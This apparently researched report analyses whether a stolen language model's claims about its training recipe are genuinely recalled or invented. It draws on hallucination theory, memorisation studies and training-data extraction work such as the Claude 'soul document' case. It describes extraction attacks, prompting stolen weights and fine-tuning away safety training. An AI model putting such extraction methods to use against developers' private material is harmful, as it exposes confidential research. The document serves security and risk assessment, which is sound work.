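# Telling recalled training recipes from invented ones in a stolen AI model

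## What could a stolen model reveal about how it was made?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by estimating which token is likely to come next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which RAND, an American policy research organisation, defined in 2024 as all the learnable parameters that come out of training on massive datasets. A large model has billions of weights, saved in files. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's consent.

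A model's weights result from a recipe, which consists of the developer's choices of data, architecture (the layout of the network), optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights during training), schedule and hyperparameters (settings fixed in advance), and the order in which the developer applies them. Each training run also has its own details, such as its final learning rate or test score. If a developer trains a model on its own internal research, the model might state such details when asked. It might also make them up, and a thief would have no list of correct answers to check against.

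### Why a recipe is worth stealing

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It starts from measurements showing that, from 2012 to 2023, the compute (processing work) language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which roughly tripled effective compute each year. Someone who steals the insights behind that trend gets some of the gain without doing the research.

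An insight also outlasts any one model. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A thief who had obtained the technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. According to the RAND report, a recipe helps only someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them could still sell it.

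DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported $5.6 million of compute for the final training run of its V3 model. It said this figure excluded the earlier research behind the recipe and the ablation experiments, which change or remove one ingredient to see what it contributes. A thief who learned true details of such experiments could skip some of them.

### What the weights give away

The stolen files show some of the architecture. A reply to the forum question *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* says a thief gets at least a list of tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) and their sizes, and probably a useful name for each. Most training choices are less obvious from the files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training tricks that are virtually invisible from outside an organisation. They add in a footnote that access to weights can reveal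 some of the algorithmic innovations behind them, but they don't say which ones or how.

Dave Banerjee is more sceptical in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, arguing that stolen weights reveal the architecture and not much else, so the thief gains little research insight. He makes exceptions for online learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while it is in use, and for models trained on their developer's internal documents, because a thief could extract the trade secrets by prompting. Banerjee calls his piece hastily written and offers no evidence that any developer trains models on such documents. A commenter doubts that current models' training data contains such secrets, or that anyone could prompt them out. Banerjee's view is compatible with the RAND footnote, since "some innovations" may mean little more than the architecture.

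Private research can enter a model's training data in several ways. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, divides training into pretraining on a very large body of text, fine-tuning on example prompts and responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer could add design documents, code and experiment logs at the first or second stage, for instance to build an assistant for its own researchers. Staff can also supply this material unintentionally if the developer trains on what users type. The survey recounts that Samsung employees shared internal code and meeting notes with ChatGPT, whose developer could use such conversations for training.

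A model can retain information from such material without memorising it word for word. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish between memorised text, memorised facts, and memorised ideas and algorithms, which a model may be able to describe as a series of steps. A test score in a log entry would be a fact. The reasoning behind a training trick in a design document would be an idea, and might be more valuable to a thief.

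Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase can pass on algorithmic details to staff who lack permission to see them. The second of their five security levels includes a rule against using highly sensitive insights indiscriminately as training data for models with externally exposed outputs. Developers should review such uses and restrict them to models deployed "within the same security boundary". This restriction is sensible while the boundary holds, but theft of the weights takes the model outside it. A model that was safe to train on internal research because only insiders could query it then becomes the one that reveals the most to a thief.

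### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a developer trained a model on its research records, someone stole the weights, and the model answers the thief's questions. The last assumption favours the thief, but it is reasonable to plan around. The thief runs the model on its own machines, where the developer can't filter the outputs, and, as Banerjee notes, could fine-tune away the safety training.

In an invented example, a thief asks a stolen model for its learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the weights as the run progresses. The model outputs a description in which the rate rises to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value. This description could have any of four origins.

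| Kind of statement | Where the schedule came from | Is it true of the run in question? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled from private material | A log or settings file from the developer's own research | Usually, unless the file described another run or a plan that changed |
| Recalled from public papers | A published account of some other model | Only if the developer used the same schedule |
| Informed guess | General knowledge of what a run of this size tends to use | Quite possibly, since developers share many habits |
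| Confabulation | Nowhere: the numbers only fit the sentence | Only by luck |

One reply can mix public facts, private facts, guesses and inventions. The cosine curve might come from a public paper and the peak value from a private log, while the 2,000 steps are invented. A model trained to continue text fluently will supply a number whether or not it learned one. The thief wants details that are both true and unavailable elsewhere. The thief gains nothing from a fact in a public paper, and could get a good guess from a model that never saw the private material.

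Confirming that the schedule is correct would not show where it came from. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a model can answer a factual question correctly by memory, reasoning or hallucination, and the correct answer does not show which. In one of their examples, the training documents state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at a certain university. A capable model can then infer where A studies, even though no document states it. Their cleanest test of memory is counterfactual, which means training the same model again without the record in question and checking whether it still produces the answer. The developer could do that at great expense, but the thief has neither the record nor the rest of the training data.

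Some outputs are easier to identify as recalled. The survey makes an exception for personal identifiers, social security numbers and long verbatim passages, which a model is unlikely to produce by invention or reasoning. According to an excerpt from *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), if many different outputs were plausible beforehand and the tester tried only a few prompts, a model that never trained on the target text would very rarely produce exactly that text. A matching peak learning rate of 0.0003 is therefore weak evidence of recall, because researchers choose from a short list of round numbers. A matching table of test scores to four digits would be much stronger evidence, because many other tables would have been plausible.

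But that kind of precision helps only someone who can check the model's output against the original text. A thief without the text can't tell an invented four-digit score from a remembered one. Researchers outside a developer have faced a milder form of this problem. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, recounts that Carlini and colleagues, in early work on extracting training data, had no access to the data of the model they tested, so they searched the internet for matching text. The same search wouldn't help a thief verify private research records, because a match online would show that the detail was already public.

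A match between a model's output and its training text doesn't always prove that the model memorized the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the trivial example of a model that repeats whatever the user tells it to repeat, whether or not the text was in its training data. The paper proposes comparing the result with results on similar text that the model cannot have seen, which shows how predictable such text is without memorization.

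The thief might ask the model which of its statements are memories, but research on a related question gives little reason to trust the answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour across nine evaluations, including how often they would drop a correct answer under pressure. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their measured behaviour (r = 0.04). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (r = 0.28). This evidence is indirect, because the study concerns behaviour, and a model could know its training schedule from a document in a way that it cannot know its future conduct.

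### The word confabulation

In medicine, confabulation means the false accounts that some patients, often after brain damage, give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the term entered AI research as a rival to "hallucination". Early work on text generation used "hallucination" for output that was unfaithful to a source document. Later work extended it to false statements about the world and conflicts with instructions, and some researchers now also require misplaced confidence. The paper cites a study of researchers' preferences in which about 40% favoured a third word, "fabrication".

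Definitions of confabulation differ in which errors they cover. Research on detection often reserves the term for inventions that change from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues reserve it for a wrong answer that stays wrong, without any expression of doubt, under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. If some rewording gets the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" even though they know it was Noah. A model that invents the same learning rate every time therefore doesn't meet the first definition but may meet the second. A thief cannot apply Kim and colleagues' labels, because sorting an answer requires knowing the correct one. A broad definition is more useful for the theft case. It counts any fluent, specific statement that the model made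 up as a confabulation, whether or not it varies, and even if it happens to be right.

### Measuring a check

Any method of sorting a stolen model's claims will make mistakes, and four statistical terms help describe how well it works. A claim is genuine if it is true of the developer's run. The base rate is the share of claims that are genuine before any check. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are genuine, and the hit rate is the share of genuine claims that the check accepts. Papers call the hit rate "recall", but this report avoids that term because it also discusses memory. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a random true answer above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

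If a model makes 1,000 claims, 400 of them genuine, and a check accepts 300 of the genuine claims and 200 of the 600 false ones, the check has a hit rate of 75% and a precision of 60%. If only 100 of the claims were genuine and the check worked equally well, it would accept 75 of those and 300 of the 900 false ones. The hit rate would still be 75%, but precision would drop to 20%. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, the share of claims that are genuine. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to what share of the claims a thief accepts would be genuine, and the thief does not know the base rate. AUROC figures for truth also do not show where a claim came from, since a detector can rank a fact from a public paper as highly as one from a private log.

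### Has anyone tested this?

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they train a model on a developer's research records, ask it about particular runs and score its answers against the records. A developer could do this privately, since it has the records.

*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) reports the nearest published test. The researchers told models to list everything they knew on a topic, "no more, no less". In the main task, a model had to recall every entry one person had written, and the researchers checked whether it produced the right number of documents. A model unaware of how much it knew would stop early or invent extra entries. All the models tested showed this awareness once they were large enough, though the size required depended on the architecture. If the same held for research records, a thief would get a list with fewer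 missing or invented entries than the worst case suggests. But one person's entries form a closed set that is easy to count, whereas a developer's training runs resemble thousands of publicly described ones. A model could list the right number of runs and still give the wrong learning rate for each.

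## Why does a model invent plausible training details?

When asked for a learning rate it never saw, a model often outputs a number instead of "I don't know." The best-developed explanation starts with pretraining, which adjusts a model until it gives high probability to the kind of text in its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a model that does this well must produce some falsehoods, even if its training data contain no errors.

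### Calibration and arbitrary facts

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to text, calling a model calibrated if it generates pieces of information about as often as similar ones occur in natural language. Calibration is a modest requirement, since a forecaster can meet it by giving the average annual chance of rain every day.

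The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. One example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. By contrast, the truth of 572 < 120523 follows from a rule that a model can learn. People write many sentences like the one about lunch, so a calibrated model generates many too. But the training data contain only some of the true ones, and far more false ones sound just as plausible, so most of the new lunch sentences that the model generates are false.

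The score of one training run is a similarly arbitrary fact. Kalai and Vempala remark that a model is unlikely to break off and output "I have no idea" if its training data contain no such retractions. Research records probably contain few of them. A settings file has a value in every field, so a model trained on such files learns to fill every field.

Kalai and Vempala use a deliberately simple setting in which every document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model generates text without a prompt. They expect more errors in practice, when prompts differ from the training data. They also find no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that tend to appear more than once, such as the titles of published articles. Models do invent such titles, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

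### The singleton rate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". They begin with a simpler task, labelling a proposed answer as valid or wrong. A language model can be used for this by labelling an answer valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when generating answers is at least roughly twice its error rate when labelling them. If the training data do not contain a run's score, the model has no basis for telling the true score from false ones, so it will also do badly at generating it.

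For arbitrary facts they derive a more specific bound. They assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of equally likely answers and independently of all other questions. Each training example is a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". Then, with a probability of at least 99%, every possible training method produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

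- err is the chance that the model gives a wrong answer to a question drawn in the same way as the training questions.
- sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by N.
- E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question. If questions differ, E is the smallest such number.
- N is the number of training examples.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. δ is the gap between how often the model generates such answers and how often they occur in the distribution behind the training data.

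The singleton rate comes from Alan Turing's estimate of the missing mass, the chance that the next item drawn from a source will be one that has not appeared before. He estimated it as the fraction of items so far that had appeared exactly once. If 300 of 1,000 log entries each contain a fact found in no other entry, the chance that the next entry contains an unseen fact is about 30%. A calibrated model will answer a question about an unseen fact roughly as often as the writers of its training data answered similar questions, and its answers will nearly always be wrong if there are many possible answers.

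Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

### Why later training leaves the habit in place

The bound applies only to calibrated models, and developers train their models further after pretraining. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A lookup table that answers a fixed list of questions and outputs "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of language.

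Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore only gain points, so developers who tune a model to score well also tune it to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way and the other gave at most partial credit for "I don't know". The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and subtracting points for mistakes. With a threshold of 90%, a model would lose nine points for a mistake, so guessing would raise its expected score only if the guess had more than a 90% chance of being right.

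Guessing raises a model's expected score under this grading as a matter of arithmetic. It is less certain that this is why current models guess, because Kalai and colleagues support the claim with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, not with an experiment in which different grading changed a model's behaviour. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A thief who adds "only if you know" to a question about a training run may get no better result.

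### Testing the link with once-seen facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough that they could control the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 film records, which listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of one half is consistent with the theory because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

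Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. The models hallucinated less when fewer of the facts appeared only once. Deliberately repeating examples also helped. In the smallest T5 model, showing 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chat models, so its smaller gain is probably the better guide to how they would behave.

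The experiments support the direction of the effect but not a formula for its size. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied with the model and the data, and they warn that they tested only structured biographical facts. The journal version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so the review was probably not independent of the theory.

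### Applying the bound to a developer's records

Some facts appear far more often than others in a developer's records. An architecture choice may appear in thousands of files, while the score of an abandoned run may appear in a single log. Suppose a developer trains a model on one million entries, each answering one question about the developer's research. The figures in this table are invented.

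| Kind of fact | Distinct facts | Entries for each | Total entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settled design choices | 200 | 1,500 | 300,000 |
| Run details copied into several reports | 100,000 | 4 | 400,000 |
| Run details logged once | 300,000 | 1 | 300,000 |

Details logged once make up 75% of the distinct facts but only 30% of the entries. The singleton rate in the theorem is a share of entries, so it is 0.30 here. Suppose that every question has 999 plausible wrong answers and that the model is perfectly calibrated. The bound is then 0.30 − 0.002 − 0.118, so the model will answer at least 18% of questions wrongly. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method yields a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about the singleton rate plus 13/√N, which is 31% here. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on questions like these is therefore between 18%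 and 31%.

The model could reproduce all 300,000 once-logged details correctly and still satisfy the theorem's bound, because its errors would come from questions that no entry answers. Singletons matter because they indicate how many similar facts the training data missed. If the developer put its whole archive into the training data, a thief who asked only about matters in the archive would avoid these errors. But the thief doesn't know what the archive contains. Some of the thief's questions will concern things that nobody wrote down, such as the score a run would have reached if the team hadn't stopped it, and a calibrated model will answer those too.

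The bound is also an average over questions drawn in the same proportions as the entries. A thief who asks mainly about settled design choices should see an error rate far below 18%, while one who asks about obscure runs may see a much higher rate.

The bound guarantees nothing for a small archive. With 10,000 entries, the term that depends on N subtracts 90 percentage points. *Innovation* (2026) offers a bound that is still informative in some cases where Kalai and Vempala's original one is vacuous. It is weaker by a factor of K + 1, where K comes from an assumption about how sparse true statements are, but it relates hallucination to the missing mass in the same way.

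### How much repetition a model needs

Experiments can test whether a model retains a score that it saw once. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted texts at random into the pretraining data of models with one billion or eight billion parameters. Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in a corpus of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The texts included made-up biographies with nine attributes, such as birthplace, university, email address and a random identifier.

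With 16 copies in the smaller corpus, the larger model could complete biographies with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt included the preceding text. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. A thief is usually closer to the second case, since someone who already has most of a settings file has less reason to ask about the rest.

Wei and colleagues found that a text's frequency relative to the whole corpus determined how well models memorised it. Models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared among 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text. Even a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on some benchmarks. Models also retained some parts of a document better than others, so a model might reproduce one detail of a training run and invent the next.

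The final model had not memorised texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised texts inserted only in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout. A developer who adds its research records late, to build an assistant for its staff, would therefore expose more of them to a thief than one who mixes them into the early data. When a biography was repeated many times, the model also recalled it better from the name alone if the wording varied than if the copies were exact. A design choice that many employees describe in their own words may therefore be easier to extract from a model than a log file that a backup system has copied many times.

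These models are small by commercial standards. Wei and colleagues point out that Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, and one log entry in a corpus that size would have a much lower relative frequency than any text they tested, although a much larger model would partly offset this.

### Settings follow conventions

The singleton theorem assumes that every answer to a question is equally likely. This roughly holds for the last digits of a test score, but not for hyperparameters, because developers copy settings that have worked before. For the choice of optimiser there may be only three plausible wrong answers, which would make the 2/E term 2/3, enough to cancel the bound in the example above.

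Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, and tracked how well the models predicted each person's attributes. The models quickly learned how common each value was across the population. Performance then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before the models learned which value belonged to whom.

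A model at the flat stage would give a typical value for any person, and a model that has seen too little of a training run could do the same for that run's settings. Suppose 40% of a developer's runs used one peak learning rate, 30% another, 20% a third and 10% a fourth. A model that has learned these shares but nothing about individual runs could answer by sampling from them. It would be right about a random run with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30%. If it always gave the most common value, it would be right 40% of the time. Either method would be right 0.1% of the time for a score with 1,000 equally likely values. Even the wrong learning rates would be plausible, because the developer used them in other runs.

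An invented setting can therefore reveal something true about the developer's habits while being false of the run in question. This helps a thief only if those habits are unconventional. Zucchet and colleagues, for example, used a common optimiser, AdamW, and a cosine learning-rate schedule in their experiment, and they describe their set-up as close to standard practice. The model's tendency to give typical values is most misleading where a developer's recipe departs from convention, which is also where the recipe is most valuable. If a single log records an unusual setting and thousands of public papers give the usual one, the model may well give the usual one.

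Zucchet and colleagues also found that as models learned facts about individual people, they began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in their training data. A model that has learned about many real training runs may therefore answer just as confidently about a run that never took place.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

A developer might add its research records by fine-tuning a finished model, which is much cheaper than pretraining a new one. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how adding new facts this way affects a model's accuracy. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, questions about people, places and works, using ten different prompts and taking 17 answers with each. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets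 with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions whose answers it could already produce. When accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned only a small fraction of the unknown facts, and stopping there meant they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them and answered other questions less accurately. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at the early stop and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had always got right, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the number of unknown facts learned.

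A stolen assistant that was fine-tuned only briefly on its developer's internal questions and answers may have learned the form of the answers but few of the facts. Such a model would invent many details about training runs. A model fine-tuned for longer would state more true details, at least when asked in a form close to the training data, but would make more mistakes about everything else.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer open models with up to eight billion parameters. A model trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts learned about 95% of the unknown ones, but its accuracy on other facts fell about 15 points from a peak of 93%. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions, cut that loss to about two points, and the model still learned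 the new facts. So the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found is avoidable, and a thief can't assume that a developer's fine-tuned model has it. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model still learned to answer in the right format but learned only 1% of the new facts. A developer could use this to teach a format while putting less private material at risk, though the weights may still hold facts that the model doesn't give when asked directly.

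Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss to interference between similar names. They taught models the countries of invented places, giving some places names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. The models learned the new facts completely in both cases. After a million new facts, though, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than four with the identifiers. By analogy, a developer that labels runs with random strings might add many run details without harming the rest of the model's knowledge, while descriptive labels that differ by a word or two could cause more confusion. The point about descriptive labels is a guess, because they measured harm to older facts, not mix-ups among new ones. Random labels would also hinder a thief, who would have to know a label to ask about that run.

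Private run details may be especially prone to invention because nearly all of them are new to the model. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that hallucination rose when every fact of a given type in a fine-tuning set was new, and that this mattered more than the overall share of new facts. Learning the new facts also weakened the model's attention to the key names in a question, so it relied more on the surrounding words. If asked about one run's batch size, the model could then give a plausible batch size regardless of which run the question named. Adding a small amount of familiar material late in training largely restored the attention and reduced hallucination.

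A model may also have learned a fact without being able to use it. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-2, an older Meta model, did not reliably reason about new material after fine-tuning on questions and answers about it. A stolen model may therefore state a developer's training schedule correctly but invent a reason when the thief asks why the developer changed it.

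Larger models store more facts but still fail to produce some of them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares 13 models and separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but failed to produce. The strongest models failed to produce 26 to 34% of the tested facts when they answered directly, and 11 to 12% when they could reason first. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, such failures made up more than 70% of its errors. Models had more trouble producing less popular facts even when they had stored them, and a score from one private log is very obscure. An invented score therefore doesn't show that the true one is missing from the weights, and the same model might give the true score if asked a different question.

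## What have models been shown to recall about their own training?

Outsiders can check a model's output about its training only if the developer confirms it or has published the training data. In the best-known case, a user extracted a long document from Claude Opus 4.5, which the American company Anthropic released in late 2025. An Anthropic employee then confirmed that the document was based on real training material.

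### The soul document

Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, reports that the user, Richard Weiss, was looking for the model's system message, the instructions that a developer places before each conversation. The output included a section labelled "soul_overview". Weiss was used to Claude models inventing such sections, so he had reason to doubt this one. But when he regenerated the response ten times, the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark. The document was 14,000 tokens long and described the values and conduct that Anthropic wanted from the model. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*, Reddit users also got passages from it with identical wording.

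Willison had seen the claim earlier but did not write about it until Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed it. She wrote that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning (fine-tuning on examples). She said the extractions "aren't always completely accurate", though most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

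Willison was right to wait, because a model can repeat invented text as consistently as memorised text. The soul document's length made it more likely that the model had memorised it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) cites an earlier study that required an exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, to count a passage as memorised. The document was 280 times that long, but Weiss had no original to match it against.

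Askell gave no figure for the extracted text's accuracy, and the version Anthropic released on 21 January 2026, now called Claude's constitution, doesn't supply one. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at more than 35,000 tokens, at least two and a half times as long as the extracted text. Askell had said in December that she was still revising the document and that Anthropic would release "the full version", so the extra length could come from later additions, passages the model never reproduced, or both. Comparing the two texts line by line would not separate the model's mistakes from Anthropic's edits.

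Askell also said that Anthropic's staff called the document the "soul doc", that Claude had "clearly picked up on" the name, and that Anthropic did not plan to publish it under that title. She did not explain how the name reached the model. If she is right, Claude learned an internal nickname along with the text. A developer that trains a model on internal documents could pass on codenames in the same way, and a thief could use them to ask the model better questions.

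The case shows that a model can reproduce a long private document almost word for word. It probably overstates what a thief would get from research records, because Anthropic deliberately trained the model to absorb this text. The document also sets out values and contains no settings or scores.

### Training examples from open models

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers have published both the weights and the data used in the later stages of training. The researchers had each model generate text freely in the format of those later stages, then searched the published data for the closest match to each output.

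Barbero and colleagues measured how closely model outputs matched training data in two ways. String matching compares two texts character by character and lowers the score for every change. They counted an output as memorised if its similarity was above 0.9, and almost none of 100,000 outputs from the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 qualified. They also used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With this method, they compared one million outputs with the 939,000 examples from OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning, and set the threshold at 0.95 after reading sample pairs. They estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data by a factor of at least ten. They plot the scores as histograms but give no figure for the share of outputs that passed.

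The two measures disagree partly because the model often reproduced a question with different numbers. One published pair involves a question about the price of a sari listed at 400 rupees after discounts of 10% and 5%, and its embedding score is 0.98.

| | Training example | Model's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Price after both discounts | The same, word for word |
| Answer options | 39, 37, 342, 288, 261 | 338, 277, 342, 882, 212 |
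| Formula | 400 × (90/100) × (95/100) | The same |
| Result of the formula | 342 | 324 |
| Option chosen | C (342) | A (338) |

The model kept the wording, the formula and the correct option, but swapped two digits in the result and then chose the wrong answer. In another matched pair, a girl's height changed from 55 to 54 inches, and her sister became a brother. Barbero and colleagues treat such differences as trivial because they want to know whether the outputs are useful as training data, and a maths problem with altered numbers can still teach maths. But an altered number is no use to a thief who wants to know a run's learning rate, so the embedding measure overstates how much run-specific detail a model would reveal.

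A high score doesn't prove memory either, unless the same test finds no matches for text that the model cannot have seen. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calls this a negative control, and *RECAP* (2025) ran one with books. OLMo-2-32B readily reproduced public-domain books from its training set. The controls were books published in mid-2025, after its training data ended. In a related test on smaller models, books outside the training data yielded no substantial extractions. Barbero and colleagues did not run their embedding search on the outputs of a model that had never trained on the data. Many sets of maths exercises share templates, so some of the close matches may come from general familiarity with such exercises.

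Open-Reasoner-Zero gave stronger evidence of exact recall. Its developers trained it on a public set of questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Among 100,000 outputs, Barbero and colleagues found some of the training questions reproduced verbatim, including a polynomial division with every coefficient right. This surprised them because the training does not directly teach the model to write the questions. Models can therefore reproduce exact numbers, at least within a short text that they have memorised whole.

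In an appendix they suggest a mechanism, which they call speculative, using the simpler case of supervised fine-tuning. Developers often train a model only on the answer A to a question Q. One training step of size η moves the weights θ in the direction that makes A more likely given Q. To a first approximation, the effect on the question itself is

log P(Q; θ′) ≈ log P(Q; θ) + η ∇log P(A | Q; θ) · ∇log P(Q; θ)

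where θ′ is the weights after the step. The last term is the dot product of two directions, one that makes the answer more likely and one that makes the question more likely. If it is positive, the model also becomes more likely to write the question, even though the developer never trained it to do so. A developer that fine-tunes an assistant on its researchers' queries might therefore expose what the researchers typed as well as the replies.

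Barbero and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples, after some filtering, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the original data. The model trained on extracted data scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (78.5% against 73.8%), but lower on the harder MATH set (17.1% against 20.8%) and on a test of following instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). Scores on most other benchmarks were close.

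A thief can use extracted training data without confirming that it is genuine. For example, a maths problem with a correct solution is useful even if the model made it up. Uncertainty about what the model remembers therefore protects facts about the recipe better than it protects the training data. The extraction method requires control over the input format, which a thief with the weights would have but users of a closed service normally don't.

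The million outputs covered some training examples much better than others. Barbero and colleagues found that the model was more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared in earlier stages of training, or if the data contained several versions of the same problem. This agrees with the effect of repetition that Wei and colleagues measured with inserted biographies.

### Recalling research papers

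Models may also remember the content of research documents without their wording. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) studied whether models can generate the ideas of future papers, so they had to exclude papers the models already knew. To identify these, they gave Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, only a paper's title and asked for its research problem, method and findings. They removed anything after a colon in the title, since subtitles often reveal the answer. Another model then scored the reply from 0 to 100 by how closely its meaning matched a summary made from the full paper.

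They ran this audit on 849 prominent papers from May 2023 to August 2026, each the top selection of its day on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and papers. Opus 5's recall was high for papers up to November 2025, when the monthly average was 87.9, but dropped to 52.6 for December's papers. This was near the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Each month has only 15 to 25 papers, but a 35-point drop is hard to explain by chance.

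The scores for later papers show roughly how well a model can do from a title alone. On 87 papers from May to September 2026, Opus 5 averaged 22.7. This slightly underestimates how well guessing works, because Wen and colleagues had removed every paper on which any of the five models tested scored 80 or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27.3 on the same papers, and GPT-6 Astra averaged only 1.5. Astra may have declined to guess more often, but the scores alone can't show this.

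So a strong model can give the gist of a well-known paper in its training data, and it is much less accurate about papers that weren't in the data. Two things limit the comparison with private research. Prominent papers are also covered in abstracts, news items, discussions and the related-work sections of other papers, so the training data describes each one many times in different words. The scoring also allowed for differences in detail, so a reply could describe a method correctly, give the wrong test score, and still get a high mark.

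### Recalling a single number

In the main experiment of *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data from 180 published studies and had it redo the analyses. Because the model might have remembered the published results, they ran a second test without the data. They gave it a paper's reference and one of the paper's claims, then asked whether it knew the paper and what the main test statistic was. The prompt told it not to guess and let it answer "unknown".

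Opus 4.7 reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers. Holtdirk and colleagues compared the results it recalled with the published ones using Cohen's d, which expresses the size of an effect in standard deviations. None of the recalled values came within 0.20 of the published value.

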